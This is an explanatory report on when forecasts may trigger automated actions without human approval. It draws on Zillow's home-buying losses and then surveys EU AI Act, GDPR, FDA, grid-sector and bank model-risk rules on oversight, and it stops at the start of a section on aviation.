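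Adverse selection alone doesn't explain why the losses grew so suddenly in 2021, since owners had known more than the algorithm from the start. A company can also allow for that disadvantage with lower offers or higher fees. Slower price growth explains the timing better, and the raised offers probably made both problems worse.

Operational problems also contributed to Zillow's losses. Bloomberg Businessweek found that the median time Zillow took to resell a home rose from about 50 days in March 2021 to 84 in October. Inman reports that rivals paid more for the same work, so some contractors put Zillow's projects last or stopped taking them. At $225 a day, the extra 34 days cost $7,650 per home, or about 2% of the average sale price. That is only about a quarter of the write-down, which Bloomberg Businessweek puts at about $30,000 per home.

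Bank of America's analysts suspected that Zillow had chosen risky homes. Fortune (2021) reports that they examined over 300 Zillow listings and found that the company's prices in Austin implied a rise of 27% a year since the homes' previous sale, while the local market had risen by about 6% a year. The comparison may exaggerate the problem, because some previous owners had probably renovated and Austin's prices had risen unusually fast just before.

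Bloomberg Businessweek concludes from its interviews that the fault lay in how Zillow used its tools, not in the tools themselves. This is partly persuasive, since Zillow's competitor Redfin began making more cautious offers in March 2021, while Zillow raised its own. But the two explanations are hard to separate, because a forecast that is good enough for a free website can still be wrong by several per cent too often for a business with a profit margin of 2%.

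### Six conditions for acting without approval

The three cases suggest six conditions.

| Condition | Insulin pump | Automated trading | Zillow Offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action is small | Yes, a fraction of the insulin needed | Yes, with a maximum order size | No, about $387,000 per home |
| Feedback is quick | Minutes to hours | Seconds | Months |
| The action is reversible | Partly: sugar can offset insulin | Partly: filled orders stand | Poorly: resale takes months and can bring a loss |
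| The system detects bad input | Missing or impossible readings, but not plausible false ones | Prices far from the market, but not a wrong forecast | Poorly, after Zillow cut back local checks |
| There is a tested fallback | Yes, a preset background dose | Yes, with a yearly test | Only a pause in new offers |
| Total exposure has a cap | Partly, through a delivery alert | Yes, through risk limits | Not one that stopped purchases in time |

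The first two conditions and the last work together. A rough estimate of the damage that a faulty system can do is:

damage = harm per action × actions per day × days until something stops it

In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought about 105 homes a day. If it had relied on resales to detect a mistake, and each resale took 84 days, it would have bought about 8,800 more homes before the first result. If it had overpaid by 5% on each, it would have lost about $170 million. The faulty trading algorithm acted far faster, but the repeat limit stopped it after two seconds.

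A cap on exposure stops automated actions once it is reached, even if nobody has noticed a fault in the forecast. Zillow could have limited the homes it bought each month to the number it had sold the month before, plus a fixed allowance. Its lenders did limit the number of homes it could own for more than six months, according to Bloomberg Businessweek. But that limit applied only after Zillow had bought the homes, and it put pressure on the company to sell them quickly.

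Taking many small actions is safe only if their errors are independent. Suppose each offer is typically wrong by 5%, or about $19,000. If the errors are unrelated, they almost cancel out over 9,680 homes, and the average error is about $200 per home. If the forecast is 5% too high for the whole market, the errors don't cancel, and the company loses about $19,000 on every home. Errors in insulin doses also don't cancel if the doses all rely on one faulty sensor. The damage estimate should therefore assume that every action goes wrong in the same direction.

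Quick feedback also helps only if someone treats it as a warning. Zillow had signs of trouble, including the sudden rise in accepted offers, before most of its resales. An accountant quoted by Inman said managers showed little concern as more homes sold at a loss, partly because Project Ketchup's goals allowed for some losses. A limit set in advance would have made those losses harder to explain away.

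None of the three cases involves a fully reversible action, so full reversibility can't be an absolute requirement. Actions that are hard to undo need to be smaller or have their inputs checked more strictly. Detecting bad input is the weakest point in all three cases, because checks catch missing or impossible values more easily than plausible but wrong ones. The best remedy is a second data source that doesn't have the same faults as the first.

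These conditions come from three cases and partly from hindsight, so they are more useful as questions to ask before automating an action than as proof that a system is safe.

### Applying the conditions

The city's grid operator could let software buy standby power whenever the predicted risk of a shortage is above 5%. Each purchase is irreversible but small, costing 20,000, and the meters show by the next morning whether the city needed it. The warning system from the earlier example gives a warning on about 4% of evenings, so the operator should expect one or two purchases a month. It could let the software buy up to four times a month and require a person to approve any further purchase. If the evenings were independent, purchases would exceed that limit by chance in fewer than 1 month in 100. But cold evenings come in runs, so the winter limit should be higher.

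If the software reaches the limit at a predicted risk of 8% and nobody on duty answers, it should still buy the power and call a manager, because buying is cheaper on average than doing nothing. The limit therefore triggers a review rather than strictly capping spending, which is reasonable here because buying power every evening for a month would cost only 600,000. At a trading firm, the limit should stop all further orders because doing nothing is usually the cheaper mistake.

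Limits on actions also don't protect against a failure to act. If a broken weather feed shows mild temperatures during a cold spell, the software buys nothing and never reaches its limit, just as a false low reading makes an insulin controller withhold insulin. The operator can guard against this by comparing the forecast with a simple one that doesn't use the weather feed, such as demand at the same hour the day before, and alerting staff when the two differ widely.

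The answers to these questions differ in other settings. Stopping a train after a critical bearing alarm costs about 5,000 in the earlier example, an inspection soon shows whether the alarm was right, and the train can then continue. Automatic braking is therefore worth considering if it can stop the train safely at that spot. Giving antibiotics to every patient a sepsis model flags is a poor candidate for automation. A dose can cause an allergic reaction that nobody can undo, the result may take days to become clear, and successful treatment can look like a false alarm. A hospital could instead automate a smaller step, such as ordering a blood test, and leave treatment to a doctor.

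## Which binding rules limit automated decisions based on forecasts?

No general law in the EU, the UK or the United States requires a person to approve an action just because a forecast triggered it. The rules depend on what the forecast is about and what harm a mistake could do. A demand forecast that a grid operator uses for planning is almost unregulated, but a forecast of whether one customer will pay or one patient has sepsis can face strict rules even if a person makes the final decision. The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules, but its duties for high-risk systems start only in December 2027.

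### Which forecasting systems are high-risk in the EU

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. Companies may sell and use these systems, but must meet requirements on accuracy, data, records and human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two routes into the category. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. It is also high-risk if its purpose is on a fixed list in the Act's Annex III. Four kinds of forecasting system are affected:

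- **Infrastructure.** Annex III includes safety components in road traffic, digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.
- **Credit.** It includes systems that assess whether a person is creditworthy, for example for a loan, a home or an electricity contract. Systems that rate companies, detect fraud or monitor existing loans are outside.
- **Insurance.** It includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. A forecast of a group's yearly medical costs is high-risk if it sets the group's premium. Car and home insurance are outside.
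- **Medical devices.** These take the product route. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs an outside assessment under EU device law, so a sepsis alarm would normally be high-risk.

The credit category does not include software that only values collateral. If a bank used a home-price forecast like Zillow's to value a mortgaged house, that use would not make the forecast high-risk.

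Annex III does not list rail. A bearing detector could still be high-risk through the product route, but the Act leaves the detailed requirements for rail products to rail legislation.

The European Commission reasons that involving a person in a system's decisions does not change the system's classification, because it cannot change the system's purpose. The Commission treats human oversight as a duty that follows from high-risk status, so providing it does not remove that status.

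### The exemption for preparatory tasks

A provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, can exempt an Annex III system that only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has finished, checks past human decisions for unusual patterns, or prepares for an assessment. The provider itself decides whether a system qualifies, but the European Commission wants the exemption interpreted narrowly.

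Whether a task counts as preparatory depends on what the output contains. Software that finds the relevant rules for an official assessing a benefits claim is preparatory, but software that evaluates the claim or recommends a decision is not, even if the official is free to disagree. A forecast about a particular case is an evaluation of it, so few such forecasts would count as preparatory.

The exemption never covers profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their health or reliability. Any model that predicts whether a particular person will repay a loan is therefore ineligible.

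The Commission assesses a forecasting module and a decision module as one system if they jointly influence a decision about someone, including when AI agents connect them. A company that feeds forecasts to an agent should therefore classify the whole chain rather than each part separately.

Most time-series foundation models have no high-risk purpose, but a utility that adapts a general forecasting system to control disconnections can take on the provider's duties under Article 25 of the Act. The original provider must then supply documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A utility should check for such a clause before adapting the system.

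### Planning with a demand forecast or disconnecting customers

Under the AI Act, an infrastructure system is high-risk only if it is a safety component. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, counts a component as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that serves only efficiency or convenience qualifies only if its failure would endanger health and safety.

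The Commission's draft guidelines treat a system as high-risk only if it also directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity and its user is an organization that a member state has designated as critical. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) points out that the same software would not be high-risk at a utility without that designation.

The table applies the test to five uses of a forecast, assuming the city's grid operator is in the EU and has the designation. The draft guidelines directly cover the first and last uses, and the results for the other three are inferred from those guidelines.

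| Use of the forecast | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plan which power plants to run | No | Separate systems handle safety |
| Buy standby power automatically | Probably not | Staff and automatic relays still protect the grid |
| Disconnect districts automatically before a shortage | Probably yes | The action protects the grid, and a mistake could endanger people who need power |
| Recommend disconnections for staff to approve | Probably yes | Approval does not change the system's purpose |
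| Refuse supply to people whose credit score predicts they won't pay | Yes | The score decides access to an essential service |

The draft has no example of automatic disconnection, but its list of safety functions includes triggering an action, such as a safe stop, when conditions become dangerous. Another question under the draft is whether a backup could prevent the harm. Relays that respond to falling frequency would protect the generators if the software failed to act, but they would not prevent the software from cutting off a district on a mild evening because of a broken weather feed.

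Similarly, in the road traffic examples, a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights is high-risk, but one that analyzes traffic flow without directly changing anything is not.

The draft is less consistent about warnings. It classifies anomaly detection as high-risk when it supports decisions on load distribution or shutdown, but not a system that warns the control centre of a coming outage, partly because staff choose the response. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's position that human involvement does not affect classification.

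In its May 2026 draft, the European Commission also places forecasts of grid imbalances over the next 15 minutes outside the category, although it accepts that errors in them could affect grid stability. The EU adopted the amended definition of a safety component seven weeks later. An operator whose balancing depends heavily on such a forecast shouldn't rely on the draft's example alone, because the amended Act includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

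### Oversight and monitoring under the AI Act

Article 14 of the Act does not require a person to approve each action. The provider must instead design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can do the following, according to the text that Mishcon de Reya and activemind.legal reproduce:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance
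- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system in a safe state

Automatic disconnection could meet these requirements if staff can see what the software is doing and interrupt it. Article 14 seems to allow a system that acts first and then always informs people (level 7 on the ten-level scale of automation), but not one that never informs them (level 10). The hardest requirement for a grid may be stopping the software in a safe state, because halting it during a real shortage could leave the grid overloaded. The operator would need a tested manual procedure to take over.

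The Act also places duties on deployers, the organizations that use high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 26* summary lists following the instructions, providing competent oversight, keeping logs for at least six months and informing people who are subject to AI-assisted decisions. Deployers that control the input data must ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

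The deployer must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, according to the text on Mishcon de Reya's site. It must report a serious incident immediately.

The Basel rules for banks set numerical limits, but Article 26 does not specify how many extra false alarms or how large a forecast error should lead to suspension. Deployers therefore have to choose their own limit, for example on a CUSUM chart. A hospital that monitored only AUROC might believe it was complying and still miss the kind of decline that affected the US veterans' model.

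Providers must collect performance data after a system goes on sale. The Commission must publish guidance on plans for this, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. Under Article 15, providers of systems that keep learning in use must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. This is relevant to hospitals whose alarms change the records used to train the next version.

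### The new dates

The EU postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026).

| System | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
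| Annex III uses, such as credit scoring, life and health insurance pricing, and infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices, and their safety components | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing systems intended for use by public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other systems placed on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the separate deadline for public authorities.

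This exemption could discourage useful updates. A lender whose credit model is in use before December 2027 can keep the same design without meeting the new requirements, but redesigning it to correct drift could make them all apply. The amending law's explanation of the exemption does not mention retraining, so it is unclear whether fitting the same design to newer data would count as a redesign.

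### Decisions about individuals under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already applies in every sector covered here. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The standard example is the automatic refusal of an online loan application. Article 22 does not cover a forecast that a whole city will use 500 MW, because the forecast is not about any one person.

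Organizations may make such decisions only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. Organizations that rely on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to health data.

A decision is not "solely" automated if a person has real influence over it. The guidelines of the EU's data protection authorities require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. An employee who approves every output without examining it does not meet that standard.

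Human involvement can affect whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies, but it does not change a system's classification under the AI Act. A lender whose staff carefully review each credit score may therefore fall outside Article 22 and still be using a high-risk AI system.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. It gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

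In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was too low.

The judges wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

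Under the judgment, whether a forecast supports a decision or automates it depends on how people use the forecast. If a bank receives 1,000 low scores in a year and refuses 980 of the applicants, that suggests it relies strongly on the scores, but the Court set no percentage as a threshold. The bank would have a better case that its decisions were not automated if staff checked each applicant's income and debts and usually reached the same conclusion as the score. It would need records of those checks, because staff who simply followed the scores could produce the same refusal rate.

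A model's score can therefore become an automated decision in law even if the software hasn't changed. If staff stop examining cases because they trust the score or lack time, the company that supplies it may acquire duties under Article 22 of the GDPR. The judgment concerned only credit, but the same reasoning could apply to a hospital score that largely determines who gets a treatment.

### Changes in the EU and the UK since 2025

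In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that a person subject to an automated decision is entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The case began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, but showing how different personal data would have changed the result could help. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

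In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR to make clear that a company can use an automated decision for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. The amendments to the AI Act adopted in July 2026 did not include this change.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22 with looser rules, which took effect in February 2026. Organizations can now make significant automated decisions on most of the legal grounds for using personal data, without meeting one of Article 22's three exceptions. They must still tell people about these decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The older restrictions still apply to decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data.

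The British act defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, and requires organizations to consider how far profiling contributed to the decision. A bank's decision could meet that definition if the bank follows a credit score almost automatically. UK courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but do not have to follow it.

### When American decision support is a medical device

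US law exempts some software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device. Congress set four criteria in 2016, and the software must meet all of them:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from laboratory test equipment, or patterns or signals from equipment that takes measurements of the body.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
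4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is non-binding guidance on how the agency interprets these criteria, which are law.

The FDA interprets a "pattern" as multiple, sequential or repeated measurements. A single laboratory blood glucose result is medical information, while a stream of readings from a glucose monitor is a pattern. Forecasts of a patient's vital signs usually depend on repeated measurements, so many of them will fail the first criterion for exemption. The agency gives no minimum interval between readings. It treats hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings as a pattern, but its examples of exempt functions include software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood tests.

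Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations.

**Automation bias.** The FDA also considers how automated the software is, and warns that automation bias increases when a decision is urgent.

Lawyers disagree about how much the FDA's January 2026 guidance relaxed these rules. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* describes urgency and automation bias as factors the agency removed, but according to an analysis on Mondaq, the agency moved urgency from the third criterion to the fourth. The guidance supports the second reading, since it discusses both factors at length under the fourth criterion.

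The FDA's guidance became more lenient about software that gives a single recommendation. Such software can fail the third criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The examples show how much the forecast horizon and the data matter.

| Software | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | No enforcement, if it meets the other criteria |
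| Makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours | Regulated device |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | No enforcement, if it meets the other criteria |
| Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide urgent care | Regulated device |
| Alerts staff when hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings suggest deterioration | Regulated device |

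### Applying the criteria to a sepsis alarm

The FDA gives a sepsis alarm as an example of a regulated device. The alarm fails the third criterion because it gives a specific diagnostic output, and the fourth because it supports an urgent decision. If it also analyzes hourly vital signs, it probably fails the first as well. The leniency for single recommendations doesn't apply to the alarm, because it covers only software that meets the other criteria.

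Requiring a nurse to confirm each alarm would not restore the exemption. The nurse might have an hour to act, which would not be enough time to check how the model produced the alarm, even with a list of its inputs. Replacing the alarm with a silent risk score might not help either, if the score is still meant to detect sepsis in time for treatment.

A model that predicts hospital admission or death within 90 days, like the one for US veterans, has a stronger case for exemption because doctors have time to check the patient's records and disagree. Its developer would still have to explain in plain language what data the model uses, how it was tested and how well it works for different groups of patients. The forecast horizon alone does not determine whether a model is exempt. The FDA lists software that predicts hospital stays for heart failure from daily readings as a device, because it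 considers the decision time-critical.

### Updating a regulated model

A manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device usually needs a new FDA review. This is awkward for forecasting models, which may need frequent retraining as conditions drift. In 2022 Congress therefore authorized predetermined change control plans. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes it describes without a new submission. The agency's guidance for AI recommends three parts:

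- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the new version
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes

The manufacturer of a sepsis alarm might plan to retrain the model every six months on recent local patients. The plan could allow a new version to replace the current one only if it catches at least 60% of later cases and its specificity is no lower. Otherwise, the hospital would keep the current version.

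Changes made under the plan must stay within the device's intended use. For example, a plan for retraining an adult sepsis alarm would not allow the manufacturer to extend it to children or let it order antibiotics by itself. Those changes would need a separate review.

Article 43 of the EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. Changes that the provider specified in advance and included in the original assessment do not trigger a new assessment. Under both sets of rules, the manufacturer has to decide before launch how it will respond to drift.

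### Where no rule applies

Insulin controllers and automated trading have specific rules on limits and fallbacks, but a company that automates its purchases in another sector can usually choose its own. None of the laws in this section requires a shop to have a person approve automatic stock orders, or a company to cap the number of homes it buys based on a price forecast. General law still applies to these companies. Zillow's investors, for example, sued over what the company had told them about its business, not over its decision to use an algorithm.

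Forecasts about groups can also go unregulated even when they cause serious harm. If a city underestimates demand for buses in one district and cuts the service, thousands of people may lose time or miss work. Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply because the city has made no decision about an identified person. Planning bus services is also not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses.

Very simple forecasting methods may fall outside the AI Act. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system exclude basic predictions such as a historical average, so a fallback that repeats last week's demand would probably not count as AI. An operator could therefore avoid the Act's requirements by switching from a regulated model to this fallback, even though the automatic disconnections it triggers would be just as dangerous.

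## What does official guidance advise where no rule binds?

Official advice differs on what must happen before a forecast may trigger an action. Cybersecurity agencies and North America's grid standards body want a person involved in important actions. Bank regulators want experts to test a model before its first use, but don't ask anyone to approve individual outputs. Europe's aviation regulator bases its demands on how much the system does by itself. Most of this advice contains no numbers, so each organization has to choose its own limits on errors, false alarms and automatic actions.

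### Software that controls physical equipment

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025) gives voluntary advice on using AI in operational technology, the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment such as turbines, pumps and traffic signals. Nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK, including the American cybersecurity agency CISA, published it jointly on 3 December 2025. It mainly concerns machine learning, language models and AI agents, but operators can also apply it to older statistical methods.

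The agencies distinguish passive systems, which only make recommendations, from active systems, which influence the equipment directly. Staff can put a passive system's recommendations through the same approval process as any other change to the plant. Because an active system acts directly, a problem can escalate before anyone notices. The agencies therefore advise operators to limit active control by AI when no person takes part in the decision.

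The agencies don't ban active control or say how much is too much. Where AI updates the control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to decide when a person should step in. For example, a water company could let software change a pump's speed by up to 5% and require approval for anything larger.

They also recommend sending data out of the control network to the AI system without giving that system lasting access to the network. A forecasting model connected this way can't start a pump, even if its forecast is wrong. This protection is lost if the company later connects the model's output to the controls.

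The agencies expect human oversight to catch errors and keep operators in practice. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled support the claim about catching errors only where people are better at the task than the AI. But the agencies also recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. These checks can give staff information the model lacks.

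The firmest official advice concerns language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings because they can invent plausible but false information. A time-series foundation model such as Chronos-2 is not a language model, but an AI agent that acts on its forecasts may contain one. Chronos-2 could correctly forecast an overload, and the agent could then misread the forecast and disconnect the wrong equipment. An operator should therefore apply the warning to the whole chain from forecast to action.

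### False alarms and the base rate

CISA and its co-authors want operators to know how often a system gives false alarms and misses real events, and how the false alarms compare with the base rate. An example in Dziho's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a presentation for Texas RE, which enforces grid reliability standards in Texas, shows why. Dziho trained a model to predict which connection points in a small test network were at risk of voltage problems. Among 45 test points, the model caught 16 of the 21 at risk and raised 2 false alarms among the other 24, so 89% of its alarms were right.

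Almost half of those points were at risk, which would be extraordinary on a working grid. If only 1% were at risk, about 8% of the model's alarms would be correct. The 8% is itself very uncertain because, with 2 false alarms among 24 points, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 27%.

### The generator example

The agencies illustrate their advice with a fictional company that wants to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The company aims to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and to improve the equipment's overall effectiveness by 10%. It also requires that false alarms be rare and that each alarm give staff enough context to act on it.

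"Rare" should be defined with a number. Suppose a company with many generators makes 1,000 monthly checks, and 20 of them are followed by a failure within 30 days. A sudden failure stops a generator for 72 hours, a planned repair for 24 hours and an inspection after a false alarm for 8 hours. The model catches 16 of the 20 failures.

| Hours of downtime | No model | False alarms on 5% of healthy checks | False alarms on 10% of healthy checks |
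|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden failures | 1,440 | 288 | 288 |
| Planned repairs | 0 | 384 | 384 |
| Inspections after false alarms | 0 | 392 | 784 |
| Total | 1,440 | 1,064 | 1,456 |

If 5% of healthy checks raise false alarms, downtime falls by 26% and the company just meets its target. At 10%, the model causes slightly more downtime than it prevents. The company could therefore write "no more than 5%" into its requirements instead of "rare".

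The example mentions only the risk that the company replaces equipment too early. A more dangerous risk is that staff cut back routine inspections because they trust the model, in which case a failure the model misses may do more damage than before.

The agencies also describe how to monitor such a system. The system can read the plant's data but not change anything, a statistical check looks for outliers in its downtime predictions, and a log records its inputs and outputs. The check would catch a model that suddenly predicted 500 hours of downtime. It could miss one whose predictions looked normal while generators failed unexpectedly, so the company should also compare predictions with actual failures.

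### Going back to the simpler system

CISA and its partner agencies advise operators to set thresholds in advance for returning to a system without AI, and to be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual control. Operators should also plan how to bypass the AI in an emergency. The agencies recommend asking vendors for contracts that let the operator turn AI features off, and expecting vendors to disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or act inappropriately.

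The agencies leave the thresholds to the operator. For example, the city's demand model might have a typical error of 21 MW and the fallback 30 MW. The operator could then measure the model's typical error over the latest 30 evenings and switch to the fallback if it exceeds 30 MW. If errors are independent and follow a bell curve, a model whose typical error is still 21 MW would fail this check less than once in 1,000 times, while one whose typical error had risen to 40 MW would fail it about 97% of the time.

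This rule is slow because it needs up to a month of bad forecasts. A missing weather feed or an impossible reading should trigger the switch immediately.

### Who has the last word in a control room?

In a November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time grid operations, NERC, the grid standards body, advised that the operator should have the final input on actions that AI generates. A summary by the American Public Power Association, a trade body for publicly owned utilities, quotes the paper on the rapid growth of AI products and the increasing complexity of the grid.

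On the ten-level scale of automation, the white paper's principle of final human input fits level 5 (approval) better than level 6 (veto), where an order may go out without any human input. Grid operators already automate more than this in some areas. California's market software, for example, buys ramping capacity without anyone approving each purchase. The principle is more practical for rare and serious actions, such as disconnecting a district, than for purchases made every few minutes.

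Later material from NERC and its regional bodies has not turned this principle into a rule. Dziho recommends human review of AI recommendations, describes AI as a tool and not a replacement for operators, and advises utilities to fit it into NERC's existing standards. Buchanan's *CIP Roadmap* (2026), a NERC presentation from July, covers planned changes to the security standards. NERC considered AI among the emerging risks, but attacks on AI tools ranked 18th of 21 in a survey with 88 responses. The proposed changes cover areas such as login security, encryption and cloud services, and none is specific to AI. They would address attacks, but a forecast can be badly wrong without one.

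### A file for each system

EPRI, an American non-profit that does research for the electricity industry, is preparing more detailed advice for utilities. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* reports that its new project, SAFERai.power, will produce a risk framework, templates for evidence and an open-source assessment toolkit. The framework will cover levels of autonomy, guardrails and tiers of use. The project has more than 25 founding members, including NERC, PJM, the Tennessee Valley Authority and Duke Energy. The last three all had to manage the grid through Winter Storm Elliott.

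The project's central document is the AI System Risk File, which EPRI describes as the minimum evidence for any AI use that matters. The table shows what the city's operator might write in it before letting software buy standby power.

| Part of the file | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Buy standby power when the risk of an evening shortage is above 5% |
| Origin of the data | Hourly meter readings, and weather forecasts issued by noon the day before |
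| Capabilities and limitations | Forecasts 30 hours ahead; few very cold evenings in the training data |
| Autonomy and oversight | Four purchases a month without approval, then a person decides |
| Test results | How often demand stayed below the 95% quantile in a silent run |
| Conditions of use | Only when the weather feed is working |
| Monitoring | A CUSUM chart with a limit of 84 MW |
| Incidents | Shortages the model missed, and purchases based on faulty data |
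| Reasons to reassess | A new data centre, a new model version or a CUSUM alarm |

A file like this is too much work for a low-stakes forecast, such as one of canteen sales. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026) addresses this by dividing the assessment into two phases. In the first, an organization considers what AI could do for it and what would happen if the AI failed, and it can stop there. The second covers readiness, resources and safeguards, which should be as strict as the consequences identified in the first phase require.

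### How American banks should test their models

Bank regulators concentrate on approving the model. From 2011, American banks followed supervisory guidance called SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced it with *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2. In its cover letter, the Federal Reserve attributes the revision to fifteen years of experience and to advances in modelling.

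A bank first works out how much a model matters, based on its exposure (how much business relies on its output) and its purpose. A model that manages the bank's financial risk generally counts as riskier than one that doesn't. For a model that matters little, the bank may only need to list it, monitor it and watch for changes that would make it important.

More important models need fuller validation, which has three parts. For a bank's forecast of its daily trading losses, they could work like this:

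1. **Conceptual soundness.** Reviewers examine the design, for example whether it assumes that losses follow a bell curve.
2. **Outcomes analysis.** They compare forecasts with results, for example by counting the days when losses exceeded the 99% quantile.
3. **Ongoing monitoring.** They check whether the model still works after markets or the bank's business change.

Validation generally comes before first use. The regulators allow an exception for urgent business needs if the bank pays closer attention to the model's limitations, tells the people concerned and considers controls such as limits on use. In a market crash, for instance, a bank might start using a faster-reacting model before validation is complete but limit traders to half their usual positions.

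The regulators also expect "effective challenge", a critical review of the model by people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to be objective and the standing to get the model changed. These reviewers don't need to see each forecast.

The regulators advise banks to also validate models they buy, even if the vendor keeps the code or training data secret. For a pretrained forecasting model, a bank would have to rely heavily on tests with its own data. The regulators also advise banks to look at risks that several models share. If a bank used one pretrained model to forecast trading losses, deposits and loan defaults, a single weakness could affect all three.

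### What the new bank guidance leaves out

SR 26-2 is much less detailed than SR 11-7. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), it drops detailed discussions of early warning measures, testing forecasts of trading losses, and analyzing cases where staff overrode a model. It also puts less emphasis on separating validators from developers, since the regulators now consider the rigour of a review more important than reporting lines. Banks may have gained flexibility, but a validator who is the developer's colleague has more reason to overlook a fault than one with a different manager.

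The old guidance was mainly for banks with at least $1 billion in assets, while the new guidance is mainly for those with more than $30 billion. It may still be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models.

Generative AI and agentic AI are outside the guidance because the regulators consider them new and fast-changing. Other kinds of AI are covered. This creates two problems for forecasting:

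- The regulators do not define generative AI. A model like Chronos-2, which predicts quantiles directly, looks like ordinary predictive AI. Sundial generates whole possible futures, so a bank could argue either way.
- If an AI agent sells shares in response to a forecast, the guidance covers the forecast but not the agent. The gap is at the point where a prediction becomes an action.

The regulators expect banks to use their general risk controls for anything outside the guidance. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the change, mentions a plan to ask for public input on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

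The regulators also say that SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticize a bank for not following it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe or unsound practices or breaks the law. The capital penalties in the Basel traffic light are separate and remain binding. A bank that skipped validation might therefore face no consequences until its losses grew.

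### Stricter expectations in Britain

The Bank of England's equivalent, SS1/23, took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks permitted to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Like the American guidance, it is not law, but the Bank's supervisors expect banks to meet its five principles. These cover identifying and classifying models, governance, model development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce the remaining risk.

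SS1/23 differs from SR 26-2 in three main ways. It makes independent validation a principle in its own right, requires a named senior manager to take responsibility for the bank's approach, and has no general exclusion for AI. A British bank therefore has less room to argue that a new kind of forecasting model falls outside the guidance. Neither document requires a person to approve each output.

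### Levels of AI in aviation

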